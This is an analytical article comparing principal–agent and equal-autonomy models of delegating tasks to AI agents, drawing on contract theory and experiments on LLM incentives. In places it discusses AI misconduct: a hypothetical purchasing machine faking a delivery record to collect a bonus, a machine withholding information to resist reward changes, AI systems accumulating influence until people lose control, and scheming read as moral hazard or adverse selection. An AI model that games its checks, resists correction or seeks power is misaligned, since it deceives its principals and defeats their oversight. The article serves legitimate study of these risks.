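# Principal–agent and equal-autonomy models of delegation between humans and machines

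## Delegation, autonomy and the two models

In delegation, one party hands a task to another, together with some authority to decide how to carry it out. Managers delegate to staff and house-sellers to estate agents, and economists and lawyers have long studied such arrangements. People began delegating to software in earnest once it could act as well as answer questions. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, treats the turning point as OpenAI's Operator, a program released in January 2025 that orders groceries and books flights by typing and clicking in a web browser.

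There are two broad ways to model the relation between people and the machines they delegate to. In the principal–agent model, people set the ends, the machine chooses the means, and people can take back the authority they gave it. In the equal-autonomy model, each side has its own ends, and neither has authority over the other without the other's consent. "Principal–agent" is a long-established term in economics and law, whereas "equal-autonomy" is only a descriptive name for positions in game theory, philosophy and law that share these assumptions and sometimes not much else.

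Suppose a research institute needs a centrifuge. Its laboratory manager tells a machine to buy one for no more than $40,000, with a service contract, before the end of the quarter, and gives it access to a purchasing account. The machine reads catalogues, asks suppliers for quotes, haggles and places an order without anyone at the institute watching each step.

### What the institute hands over

Definitions of delegation differ in what they transfer along with the task. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to AI agents fails, includes only the authority to carry out the task on a user's behalf. Guggenberger, Lämmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Task delegation from AI to humans*, adopt a definition that adds rights and responsibilities for the outcome. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, add accountability,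 clear roles and some means of establishing trust. Under the broader definitions, a machine given a purchasing account also takes on part of the responsibility if it buys a bad centrifuge. Since people disagree about whether a machine can bear responsibility, the narrow definition is the safer starting point.

Castelfranchi's *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* describes a weak sense of delegation, in which one party merely counts on what another will do anyway, perhaps without the other's knowledge. The institute delegates in this sense if it waits for a stranger's price-tracking program to publish a bargain. In the stronger sense, the delegating party assigns a task and the other party accepts it. In the institutional sense, the delegating party also empowers the other, passing on resources and some duty that used to be its own. The purchasing machine comes closest to the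 institutional sense because it has a budget and a job that the laboratory manager would otherwise do, though it is doubtful whether the machine can be said to have accepted the task.

The institute is the principal, the party for whom the task is done and who sets its goals. The machine is the agent, the party that acts for the principal. The institute gives the machine a mandate, a revocable authorisation to act on someone's behalf within stated limits (here, one centrifuge for at most $40,000 this quarter). The supplier is a third party with its own reasons to care whether the mandate is genuine.

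### Two kinds of autonomy

Much of the confusion here comes from using "autonomous" for two different freedoms. Operational autonomy is the freedom to choose how to reach an end that someone else has set. The purchasing machine has it when it chooses the supplier and when to buy. Autonomy over ends is the freedom to choose, revise or reject the ends. A machine with that freedom might decide that the institute should have a microscope instead, or that the $40,000 would be better spent on its own computing time.

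In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Castelfranchi (1995) made much the same distinction, between executive and motivational autonomy, and held that autonomy is a relation rather than a property a thing has by itself. Castelfranchi's later conference slides (2011) specify the terms of that relation, in which X is autonomous from Y for a given goal in a given context. The purchasing machine can be autonomous from the laboratory manager in choosing a supplier but entirely dependent on the suppliers for its prices.

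Operational autonomy also has several components. Donnat, in *Governing AI Economic Agency*, divides it into eight functions: perception, modelling, planning, decision-making, execution, orchestration of other agents, memory, and learning. A machine that devises a purchasing strategy but leaves a person to place the order ranks high on planning and low on execution. A machine that follows a fixed script but spends money unattended has the opposite profile, and the two carry different risks even if their totals match. Donnat places two further functions above these, setting the direction and defining the boundaries, and assigns both to the principal. In deployed systems, the machine can take over some of the principal's role. A purchasing machine that could raise its own spending limit, for example, would be setting one of its own boundaries, even if it were still buying a centrifuge for the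 institute.

Philosophers tend to set a high bar for the freedom to choose one's own ends. In *Autonomy*, Wheeler says a fully autonomous agent must arrive at its own life-plan and adapt it in light of experience and evidence. Wheeler contrasts this with the milder autonomy of self-driving cars and automated weapons, to which people cede control within one domain. Whether any machine can have ends of its own is a separate dispute, which the definition leaves open.

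### The premises of each model

Applied to machines, the principal–agent model comes down to this:

- A person or an organisation sets the ends.
- The machine chooses the means, within the limits of its mandate.
- The principal can narrow or withdraw the mandate without the machine's agreement.

And the equal-autonomy model to this:

- The human side and the machine side each have ends of their own.
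- Neither has authority over the other unless the other has agreed to it.

The first list does not imply that the machine wants to serve the institute, gains anything by doing so, or consented to it. It also does not guarantee that the machine's behaviour aims at the end the institute set. If the behaviour aims at something else, there is interest divergence, and the model still applies.

This relation assumes less about the agent than the one economists study. Guggenberger and colleagues quote the classic definition by Michael Jensen and William Meckling (1976), in which one or more persons engage another person to perform a service and delegate some decision-making to that person. The theory assumes that both parties are self-interested and differ in their attitudes to risk, and its aim is to find the contract that governs their relationship most efficiently. An economist's agent therefore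 already has interests, and will turn the job down if it offers less than the outside option (what the agent gets if there is no agreement). An economist's principal and agent satisfy the equal-autonomy premises before they sign a contract.

In law, an agent is someone with the power to create legal relations between the principal and third parties, such as a contract of sale with a supplier (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's digest of the common law, the relationship requires the assent of both principal and agent. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that software does not assent. They add that a human agent has something to lose, since one who is authorised to spend $100 on a courier and spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50. The law does recognise agency of necessity, which arises without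 consent in narrow circumstances, but the consent it dispenses with is the principal's, not the agent's.

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) concludes that applying agency law directly to machines is not the best way to understand them, and instead uses that law to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet. This seems the right way to borrow from agency law. The principal–agent model of machines keeps the division between ends and means and the power to revoke, but drops pay and consent.

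On the other side, Promise Theory states the no-authority premise most bluntly. The theory dates from 2004 and grew out of CFEngine, a program whose autonomous agents manage computers in datacentres. Its basic rule is that no agent can make a promise on behalf of any other. Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, applies the rule to both people and machines. If one party offers $b_i$ and the other accepts $b_j$, only the overlap, $b_i \cap b_j$, passes between them. For example, if a machine offers to buy centrifuges and freezers for an institute that accepts help with centrifuges and microscopes, it buys only centrifuges. An attempt to get compliance without prior acceptance is an "imposition", and Burgess thinks impositions generally work badly. *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014) states that imposing an obligation on another agent can count as impairing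 its autonomy.

However, Promise Theory supplies only half of the equal-autonomy model, because it requires agents to be independent but not to have goals. It counts anything as an agent if no outside influence fully determines what it does, so door handles and cells qualify.

A second difficulty is that the two models no longer differ if submission under threat counts as consent. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, holds that there is no prior authority between software agents, and that even among people subordination rests on mutual consent, including consent given under threat of force. By that reasoning, a machine that complies because the institute can switch it off has also consented. The equal-autonomy premise therefore has to mean an agreement that the party could really have refused.

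### What "equal" has to mean

At least four things could be equal here, and most of them are beside the point.

Being more capable than a person does not give a machine equal autonomy. A machine may compare four hundred quotes while the laboratory manager reads three, and still work under a mandate that the manager can cancel with a click. A less capable machine could still have as much autonomy as the manager.

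Bargaining power depends largely on outside options, and one party can have far more of it than the other while both remain free to walk away. A small laboratory buying a part from its only manufacturer will pay too much, but the manufacturer has no authority over the laboratory.

Legal standing (the capacity to own things, make contracts and go to court) does not determine which of the two models applies. Donnat treats legal recognition as a gate between the human and machine economies, separate from how much a machine decides for itself. A legislature could let the machine hold the purchasing account in its own name while the institute keeps the right to tell it what to buy. A machine could also pursue its own ends without any legal standing.

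The equal-autonomy model therefore requires the machine to have authority over ends. If the machine loses that authority, the institute is in charge again, however clever, well placed or legally recognised the machine is.

A human–machine team can work without a hierarchy between its members. Designers of such teams want machines that show their status, behave predictably, and both give and take direction. Tomašev and colleagues likewise allow for delegation between agents of equal standing. If the purchasing machine asks a technician to measure a doorway and then accepts her correction about the floor loading, neither is the other's boss during this work. But both are getting a centrifuge into the building because the institute wants one, and the institute can cancel the purchase.

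### The mandate test

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, September 2026) presents a theory that classifies a machine agent as delegated or autonomous by whether anyone holds an operative mandate over it. A mandate is a record that the principal creates by an act of authorisation and can revoke, and that gives rise to the agent's behaviour on the principal's behalf. It covers goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints. If $J_t$ is the mandate in force at time $t$, the agent is delegated when $J_t \neq \emptyset$ and autonomous when $J_t = \emptyset$.

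Neither the origin of a machine's goals nor its ownership determines which model applies, although people often treat them as decisive. A machine can be autonomous even if somebody else wrote its goals, provided that nobody kept authority over how it pursues them. An owner keeps the machine running and can shut it down, which ends its operation, whereas revoking its mandate ends its authority to act for the principal. A vendor may have the power to shut the machine down while a customer has the power to revoke its mandate.

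Only agents take the test. To count as one, a system needs standing intentions, perception of its situation, some appraisal of what matters in it, selection among permitted behaviours, and revision in the light of feedback. Crossing that requirement with the mandate gives four classes:

| | Mandate in force | No mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the minimum for agency | delegated agent | autonomous agent |
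| Falls below it | delegated system | unmandated system |

The work is conceptual, and Dias Ferreira reports no experiments. Its practical appeal is that one can look up a record of authorisation but not a machine's "own goals". However, the theory depends heavily on the word "operative". One example of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself. The researchers who run such a program can presumably change its objective, and under the theory's rule an owner who records goals and keeps the authority to override them is a principal, so the program would be delegated rather than autonomous.

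Being "autonomous" in this sense is also not the same as having equal autonomy. If an agent has no mandate, nobody is directing it on their own behalf, but it may or may not have ends of its own, and its owner may still be able to switch it off. Dias Ferreira wants every agent to have an identifiable owner who can do so.

### Hard cases

A thermostat has at least a minimal mandate, because someone sets the temperature it should maintain and can change it at will. But it does not appraise or select anything, so Dias Ferreira classes it as a delegated system, not an agent. The principal–agent premises lead to the same conclusion, since the thermostat has no choice of means.

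The owner of a self-driving car picks the destination and can override the trip, so the car is a delegated agent with a great deal of operational autonomy. The usual term "autonomous" describes only how little help the car needs on the road.

An employee also works under delegation, since the employer sets tasks and can withdraw them. But the employee has her own ends, agreed to the arrangement and can resign. Employment is a principal–agent relation that two equally autonomous parties created, so both models describe it. The purchasing machine has only the principal–agent relation. Analogies between machines and staff mislead because they assume a consenting person, and nobody has shown that the machine is one.

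Corporations are harder to classify. A company owns property, signs contracts and appears in court in its own name. If the institute hires a purchasing firm, the firm works under a mandate like any other agent, but it is less clear whether anyone holds a mandate over the firm itself. Shareholders can replace the directors, but the firm's contracts bind the firm rather than the shareholders, and in law it does not normally act as their agent. On a strict reading, the mandate test might therefore make the firm autonomous and the shareholders merely its owners. Yet groups of people chose every end the firm pursues. A machine that acquired the same legal form would gain legal standing, but this would not give it any ends.

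Now suppose that the institute closes, its staff disperse, and the machine goes on ordering equipment from an account that still has money in it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) describes a design for identifying software agents on decentralised networks that keeps two records for such cases. Ownership ties a machine to the human responsible for it, and delegation grants a permission for a fixed period, with early revocation if the machine misbehaves. If the institute had granted a permission of that kind, the orders would stop when it expired. If the permission had no end date, no one is left who can revoke it. There is then no operative mandate, and by the mandate test the machine has become autonomous, though its code has not changed. It seems odd to call this machine one party among equals when it is still working through the purchase list of an organisation that no longer exists. The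 case is probably the clearest evidence that freedom from a principal differs from autonomy over ends.

In the last case, AI systems delegate tasks to people. Guggenberger and colleagues studied such systems through a literature review and interviews. One example is a breast-screening product from Vara, which handles mammograms when its confidence is high and refers the rest to a radiologist. The combination was more accurate than either alone. They also cite Andreas Fügener and others (2022), who found that mixed teams did better when the AI system delegated to the person than the other way round, because people misjudge which tasks they are good at. Tomašev and colleagues, however, point to ride-hailing and logistics firms, whose software allocates work and sets performance targets, and to a growing literature that links these systems to stress and worse jobs.

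Guggenberger and colleagues call the AI system the "principal" in these cases. On the definitions above, that is a mistake, or at least a different use of the word, because the screening system has mammograms read for the clinic and its patients, not for itself. A better term is Dias Ferreira's "delegator", which means whoever assigns a task, even if they are several steps removed from the principal. In the same theory, authority can shrink along a chain of delegation but cannot grow, so the purchasing machine may send a technician to measure a doorway only if the institute gave it that power. A machine would be a principal in the full sense only if it assigned people work towards goals it had set for itself.

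### Payoffs and equilibria

Game theory gives both models a common notation. A payoff is a number that shows how highly a party ranks an outcome. It need not be money, and it implies nothing about feelings, or about whether the party is entitled to pursue what it ranks highly. (Not every theory in the equal-autonomy family uses payoffs. Burgess makes no assumption that agents decide by weighing up utility.)

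Suppose the institute can write the machine a detailed brief or a short one, and the machine can search the whole market or only suppliers that have a commercial deal with its operator. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented, with the institute's listed first and the machine's second.

| | Whole market | Partner suppliers only |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed brief | 6, 3 | 3, 4 |
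| Short brief | 5, 1 | 4, 2 |

A detailed brief takes staff time that the institute values at 2. It improves the purchase for the institute by 3 if the machine searches the whole market, but by only 1 if it does not. A detailed brief is worth 2 to the machine, and staying with the partners is worth 1.

A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for a party whatever the other does. Searching only the partners is dominant for the machine, which gets 4 instead of 3 when the brief is detailed and 2 instead of 1 when it is short. The institute has no dominant strategy, because it does better with a detailed brief if the machine searches widely (6 instead of 5) and with a short brief if the machine searches only the partners (4 instead of 3).

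A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which neither party can gain by changing only its own choice. The only one here is the short brief with the partner search, which gives the institute 4 and the machine 2. Switching alone would reduce the institute's payoff to 3 or the machine's to 1. Both would prefer the top left cell, at 6 and 3, but they can reach it only if both switch.

The same table can describe either model, but the models differ in who may change it. Under a mandate, the institute can forbid the partner search, which removes the right-hand column. It then writes the detailed brief, and the result is 6 and 3. Between parties of equal autonomy, neither can forbid the other's choice. The machine can promise to search the whole market, but once it has the detailed brief, it gets 4 by breaking the promise and 3 by keeping it, so the two sides need a way to make promises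 binding. The institute's prohibition, in turn, works only if the institute can find out which search the machine ran, a problem economists call hidden action.

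## The principal–agent model: people set the ends, the machine chooses the means

The institute can see whether a working centrifuge arrives on time, and can tie a reward to that, even if it never learns which suppliers its purchasing machine searched. Bengt Holmström's 1979 paper "Moral Hazard and Observability", which Social Science Space highlights in its account of the field, deals with how to pay people when only their results are visible. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström* (2016) gives the scientific background to the economics prize the two men shared for contract theory.

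### The hidden-action model

Moral hazard arises when the principal cannot observe how the agent acts and their interests differ. Economists usually study it with the hidden-action model, which *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) describes as arguably the central model of contract theory. The moves come in this order:

1. The principal offers a contract, which fixes a payment for each result that both sides can observe.
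2. The agent accepts or refuses. If it refuses, it gets its outside option.
3. The agent chooses how to do the work, and the principal does not see the choice.
4. The agent's work and luck together produce a result.
5. The principal pays the amount that the contract fixes for that result.

The principal cannot reliably infer the agent's conduct from the result, because luck can make careful work fail and careless work succeed.

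The principal designs the contract by predicting what the agent will do at steps 2 and 3. To take the job, the agent must expect at least as much from it as from its outside option. This is the participation constraint. To work carefully once it has the job, it must expect at least as much from careful work, after the cost of care, as from careless work. This is the incentive constraint. Suppose careful work succeeds with probability $p_H$ and careless work with probability $p_L$, care costs the agent $c$, and the outside option is worth $u_0$. If the contract pays a bonus $b$ for success and nothing for failure, the two constraints are

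$$p_H b - c \ge u_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_H b - c \ge p_L b.$$

By convention, an agent that is exactly indifferent does what the principal prefers.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Success is worth 100 to the principal. Care raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8 and costs the agent 6. The agent's outside option is worth 0. Pay cannot be negative, so the principal cannot fine the agent for failing.

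If the principal can see how carefully the agent works, she pays 6 for careful work and nothing for careless work. The agent accepts, the expected value of the result is 80, and the principal keeps 74.

If the principal cannot see whether the agent takes care, a flat payment of 6 gives the agent no reason to do so, because the agent collects it either way and saves 6 by being careless. She needs to offer a bonus $b$ large enough that $0.8b - 6 \ge 0.5b$, so at least 20. At 20, her expected payment is $0.8 \times 20 = 16$. The agent spends 6 of this on care and is left with 10, and the principal keeps 64.

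| | Care visible | Care hidden, bonus of 20 | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Expected value of the result | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Expected pay | 6 | 16 | 0 |
| Agent's gain after the cost of care | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Principal keeps | 74 | 64 | 50 |

The agent's 10 is an agency rent, the amount an agent receives above the minimum it would accept for the task. It receives this rent because the principal cannot observe the agent perfectly. The bonus is still worth paying, since without it the agent would work carelessly and the principal would get an expected 50.

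The participation constraint does not affect the size of this bonus. The agent could work carelessly at no cost and still collect the bonus half the time, so the job already beats an outside option of 0. *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (2024) makes the general point that if the agent can always do nothing at no cost, and pay cannot be negative, any contract that satisfies the incentive constraint also satisfies the participation constraint. If the outside option were 15, the agent would turn down a job that left it with 10. The principal would have to add 5 to its pay, and the agent would earn no rent, because it would get only what it needed to accept.

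The rent also depends on the rule against negative pay. If the principal could impose fines, she could pay 10 for success and charge 10 for failure. The gap would still be 20, so the agent would still take care, but its expected pay would be $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 10 = 6$ and the rent would disappear. Competition does not remove the rent in this example. A rival that offered to work for a bonus of 10 would make 2 by being careful and 5 by being careless, so it would be careless, and the principal would do better to refuse the offer.

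In general the rent is $p_L c/(p_H - p_L)$, which grows as careless work becomes more likely to succeed. If careless work succeeded 70% of the time, the bonus would have to be 60 and the principal would keep only 32. She would do better to pay nothing and keep 70. The loss from moral hazard in such cases is the careful work that goes undone, which here would have added 10 to the expected result and cost only 6.

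In the original example, perfect monitoring is worth up to 10 to the principal, the difference between 74 and 64. Imperfect monitoring can capture much of this. Suppose a check flags careless work half the time and never flags careful work, and the principal withholds the bonus when the check flags the work. A careless agent then collects the bonus only a quarter of the time, so a bonus of about 10.9 is enough to induce careful work. The principal keeps about 71.3, before paying for the check.

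### Whether machines fit the premises

The agent in the example finds taking care burdensome, values the payment, can refuse the job, and knows no more about the contract than the principal assumes. It is not obvious that any of this is true of a machine.

A program does not get tired or bored, but extra care does use computing time, and somebody pays for it. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, model an agent that secretly chooses which language model to run and how many tokens (the small pieces of text for which vendors charge) to spend on a job. Spending $x$ tokens produces quality

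$$q(x) = M(1 - e^{-kx}),$$

where $M$ is the best the model can do and $k$ is how quickly it approaches that level. The agent receives a share $\alpha$ of the value it produces and pays $c$ per token. It spends nothing unless its share exceeds $\tau = c/(Mk)$. If only one model is available, the principal does best by offering a share of $\sqrt{\tau}$.

Suppose $M$ is 100 and $\tau$ is 0.04. The best share is then 0.2, quality is 80, and the principal keeps 64. The agent collects 16, spends about 6.4 on tokens, and is left with about 9.6. These figures are almost the same as those in the bonus example, with tokens in place of care.

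An agent with two models to choose from switches abruptly from the cheap one to the capable one when its share passes a threshold, provided the capable model needs a larger share than the cheap one to be worth running at all. A principal may therefore offer a larger share than she otherwise would to trigger the switch. Paying by the token is a poor alternative because, as Sreenivas and Larson point out, it rewards long-winded answers and lets the agent secretly use a cheaper model.

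However, these costs fall on whoever runs the machine and pays for its computing, normally a company. The moral hazard is between the customer and the company, and a good contract can reduce it. Sreenivas and Larson calibrated their model on six pairs of publicly downloadable language models and found that simple learning algorithms, one for each side, settled on contracts close to the predicted ones. But they built the payoffs into those algorithms, so the result does not show whether pay motivates a language model.

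Most of the direct evidence so far suggests that offering language models money does not improve their work. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as counting zeros in a table and solving small sudokus. Promises of money for correct answers had no detectable effect. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models already scored 100% on the addition task and at least 90% on three others, and nobody paid them. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that offering money to one small model, Mistral 7B, raised its self-reported motivation before the task from about 81 to 85 but slightly lowered its measured performance, from 5.11 to 5.01.

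Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a better-controlled test. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, until they could predict each model's choices with about 94% accuracy. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Work done for an outcome the model ranked high beat work for one it ranked low in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Simply urging the models to do well improved their work in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, which shows that they were capable of better work.

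The results change when the payoffs are part of the task. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), a model can take a private reward of 0.35, or give it up and pay a fee to uncover a hazard that threatens another player. Uncovering the hazard earns the team 1, of which the model gets a share. The model gains by helping only if its share is greater than 0.35 plus the fee, so with a fee of 0.10 it needs more than 45%. Across the fees tested, GPT-5.6 Sol never paid just below this threshold and always paid just above it. Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra also changed their behaviour close to the threshold. Fable 5 mostly ignored it, and uncovered the hazard in 97.9% of the cases where it stood to lose by doing so, although its answers showed that it could rank the payoffs correctly.

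This contradicts the other experiments less than it might seem to, because the score was the stated objective of the game. A model that maximises a score in its instructions is pursuing an end that someone has set for it, which is different from working harder for a wage. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) states the general condition that a contract gives an agent an incentive only if the agent's policy (the rule by which it chooses what to do) can respond to the contract. It proposes measuring this responsiveness instead of assuming it.

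The bonus example shows what happens when the condition fails. If the machine's objective gives each unit of pay a weight $v$, the incentive constraint becomes $0.3vb \ge 6$. The bonus must be at least 20 when $v = 1$, as before. It must be at least 200 when $v = 0.1$, which is twice what success is worth, and no bonus is large enough when $v = 0$.

The designer then has to change the machine's objective. If she gives success a weight of 20, careful work scores the same as careless work after subtracting its cost of 6, and any greater weight makes it score higher. The arithmetic is the same as for the bonus, but the institute doesn't pay the weight to anyone. It pays 6 for the extra computing and keeps 74, and there is no agency rent.

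The model also assumes that the agent can turn down the job for a better offer elsewhere, which the purchasing machine cannot do. Language models do decline some requests, and Zhou and Ackerman had to filter out refusals when they attached harmful outcomes to a task, but these refusals depended on the content of the request. The vendor can refuse in the economic sense, by withdrawing the product or raising its price. Losing this premise matters less than one might expect, since the participation constraint had no effect in the example.

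The premise about information is more troublesome. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) describes a standard model in which both sides know the costs, the values of the results and the odds, and the principal is missing only one thing, the ability to observe the agent's action. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) allows the agent's beliefs about how its actions affect the world to differ from the principal's, and warns that a principal who ignores this may offer a poor contract or one the agent rejects. It proposes that the principal estimate the agent's beliefs from its behaviour, then compute the cheapest contract that works given those beliefs.

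Suppose the agent in the bonus example believes that care raises the chance of success only to 0.7. It would then need a bonus of 30 to work carefully. If the principal offers 20, it works carelessly and she keeps 40, which is less than the 50 she would have had with no bonus.

The principal does worse if the machine has an option she has not thought of. Suppose it can fake a delivery record, at a cost of 1, that passes for success whether or not a working centrifuge arrives. Faking the record earns the machine 19, compared with 10 for careful work. If a working centrifuge still arrives half the time, the principal keeps 30. Her calculation was correct for the two actions she knew about, but it left out this third one.

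### Unfinished contracts and misspecified rewards

Giving the machine a weight on success avoids the rent, but only if the designer can define success. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) compare this difficulty to the problem of incomplete contracts, which economists and lawyers have studied for decades. Ideally, the parties would sign a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world, but real contracts are incomplete. The machine-learning counterpart of the contract is the reward function, which assigns a numerical score to what the system does in each situation. Real reward functions are misspecified, meaning that they diverge from what people value in situations the designer did not cover.

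Contracts and reward functions also have gaps for similar reasons. Nobody can foresee every case, and covering even the foreseeable ones may not be worth the work. People leave some terms out of a contract because no court could verify them, and designers leave some goals out of a reward function because no known technique can teach them. Both may also leave gaps on purpose, planning to renegotiate the contract when they know more or revise the reward after watching the system run. A reward can therefore be misspecified even when the engineering is careful.

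The institute's instructions are incomplete in this sense. They cover the price, the service contract and the deadline, but not whether the centrifuge will run on the laboratory's power supply, which a human buyer would probably ask about.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate the difference between a robot and a human agent with an example from earlier work on AI safety. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Someone later puts a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because the reward function gives the vase no value. A human mover working on the same terms would walk around it. Her contract does not mention vases either, but law and custom add implied terms. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose future work or feel ashamed.

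A rule about vases would not be enough. If the boxes hold medical supplies that trauma patients urgently need, perhaps the mover should let the vase fall, unless it is a sacred object whose destruction the patients themselves would dread. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore doubt that anyone can write a community's norms into a machine. They conjecture that a robust solution needs machines that can predict what the people around them would condemn.

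The analogy explains why gaps arise better than it explains how to fill them. The mover avoids the vase because other people can threaten interests that her employer did not give her, such as her savings and her reputation. A robot that maximises a reward has nothing comparable to lose. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that such penalties seem hard to apply to machines, and suggest building in a loss whenever the machine predicts that people would judge an act wrongful. But a designer would have to specify that loss as part of the objective, and it could be incomplete too. Some current models, however, do seem to supply terms that their task leaves out. In explaining why it uncovered the hazard in Malenfant's game, Fable 5 sometimes acknowledged its own loss and gave priority to the other player's safety.

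Some economic results apply to machines without any assumption about shame or wages. Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when an agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them, it may be better to weaken the reward for the measurable ones. If the institute scores its machine heavily on price, the machine may choose a supplier with low prices and very poor repair service. Giving price less weight may get the institute a better centrifuge overall, even if it pays more.

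Renegotiation applies less well to machines. If a contract turns out badly for the principal, a human agent may demand compensation for changing it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a sufficiently strategic machine might likewise need to be "bought out" of its old reward function, or might withhold information to stop people from rewriting it. They call this speculative. Under a revocable mandate, the institute owes the machine nothing for changing its instructions, so the problem arises only if the machine can obstruct the change.

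*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) cites a line of research built on the parallel between principal–agent problems and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want.

### The dispute over catastrophic agency failure

If machines are agents in the economists' sense, economics may help us predict how badly delegation to very capable ones could go. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a gradual catastrophe in which AI systems pursue easily measured proxies for what people want, some begin to seek influence, and people eventually lose control of events. Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that the economic literature on agency does not support this scenario.

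Hanson finds it plausible that agency rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the activity. If success in the bonus example were worth 200 and care cost 12, the rent would double to 20, but the principal's share would also double to 128. Delegating would leave people worse off only if their losses grew much faster than their gains.

Hanson adds that researchers have found many things that make agency problems harder, including hidden information, noisy results, impatience, unusual agents and agents that can coordinate with each other. They have not found that cleverer agents make these problems worse, other things being equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, which are in a sense infinitely clever, and still predict modest rents. Hanson asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing someone to manage the kingdom, and doubts that the child would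 do worse with a more capable adviser. He concludes that those who think AI is a special case bear the burden of argument.

Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019) discusses young monarchs deposed by their own advisers. Richard III was protector to Edward V of England but deposed him, and the boy was probably murdered. Ten-year-old Athitayawong of Ayutthaya was removed by his chief administrator after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists study agents in places where institutions punish serious abuse, and that Hanson's conclusion depends on such institutions also being able to restrain powerful AI. A commenter objected that a list of deposed children proves little unless we know whether advisers depose children more often than adults. That is a fair objection to the examples, but it doesn't refute the argument about institutions.

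Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson wrote the fullest reply in 2020, after consulting several economists. They asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous agency rents, and he said it did not. The AI systems in it earn ordinary rents and do harm later, when they use the influence they have accumulated. An agent that saves its wages and later buys a gun to shoot the principal has not earned a larger rent than one that spends them harmlessly, so rents measure only part of what can go wrong.

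Their most serious objection is that the literature rarely considers a principal who is less capable than the agent. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal's rationality was more limited than the agent's. They also call the models brittle because the conclusions can change completely with the assumptions, so results about salespeople may not carry over to AI systems. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, similarly show that optimal contracts can be opaque and brittle, even when one can compute them. They recommend simpler contracts that pay the agent a fixed share of the result.

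Most of the models also assume that someone can enforce the contract. In the bonus example, the principal must be able to withhold the 20 when the work fails, which is impossible if the agent can simply take it. Carlier and Davidson are less worried about this assumption than Armstrong is. They think it is plausible while AI systems are about as clever as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforce the contracts, and they expect people to stop using machines whose contracts they cannot enforce. That expectation seems too optimistic, because people may not discover the problem until they already depend on the machine.

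Hanson answered that the same complaint applies to any theory, since all models rest on assumptions. He also argued that real principals often don't know what their agents can do, and that if models ignoring this had missed a large part of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. Carlier and Davidson replied that the economists they consulted found models of unaware principals uninformative, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumption about what the principal does not know.

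Carlier and Davidson have the stronger argument, as the fake delivery record illustrates. A perfectly rational agent in these models picks the best action from a fixed list, and the principal nearly always knows the list. A cleverer machine may find actions that are not on it. Faking the record gained the machine 19, but the loss to the principal could be any size, depending on what the fake concealed. The standard models cannot show that such actions are rare, because they leave them out. Hanson is still right that the literature gives no reason to expect catastrophe, and anyone who predicts one needs evidence from elsewhere. Carlier and Davidson think that new agency models could help estimate the size of AI systems' rents, which affects how much influence such systems could accumulate.

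### Systems of several AI agents

The examples so far have one principal and one agent, but many AI products split a job among several models. The purchasing machine might have one model collect quotes, another compare service terms and a third place the order, with a supervising model combining their reports. In their January 2026 position paper, *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar argue that the economists' framework suits such systems whenever some agents have information that the supervisor lacks and goals that conflict with the supervisor's.

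There is good reason to expect hidden information. Each sub-agent has its own instructions and tools, and sees things that it does not automatically pass on. To know everything, the supervisor would have to review every search and intermediate step. A human supervisor lacks the time, and if checking takes longer than doing the task, there is little point in delegating it. A supervising model can run for longer, but it processes only a limited amount of text at once and tends to lose track of details in long documents. Even a complete transcript might not help, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the computation that produced its answer.

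The evidence for conflicting goals comes from experiments on scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue aims that their principals do not share. Rauba and colleagues sort scheming into two standard economic problems. When a deployed machine secretly acts against its principal, the problem is moral hazard. When a machine hides its aims until people trust it with more power, the problem is adverse selection, in which an agent has private information about itself before the deal, like a used-car seller who knows the gearbox is faulty. They think this makes newer labels such as "covert subversion" and "deferred subversion" unnecessary.

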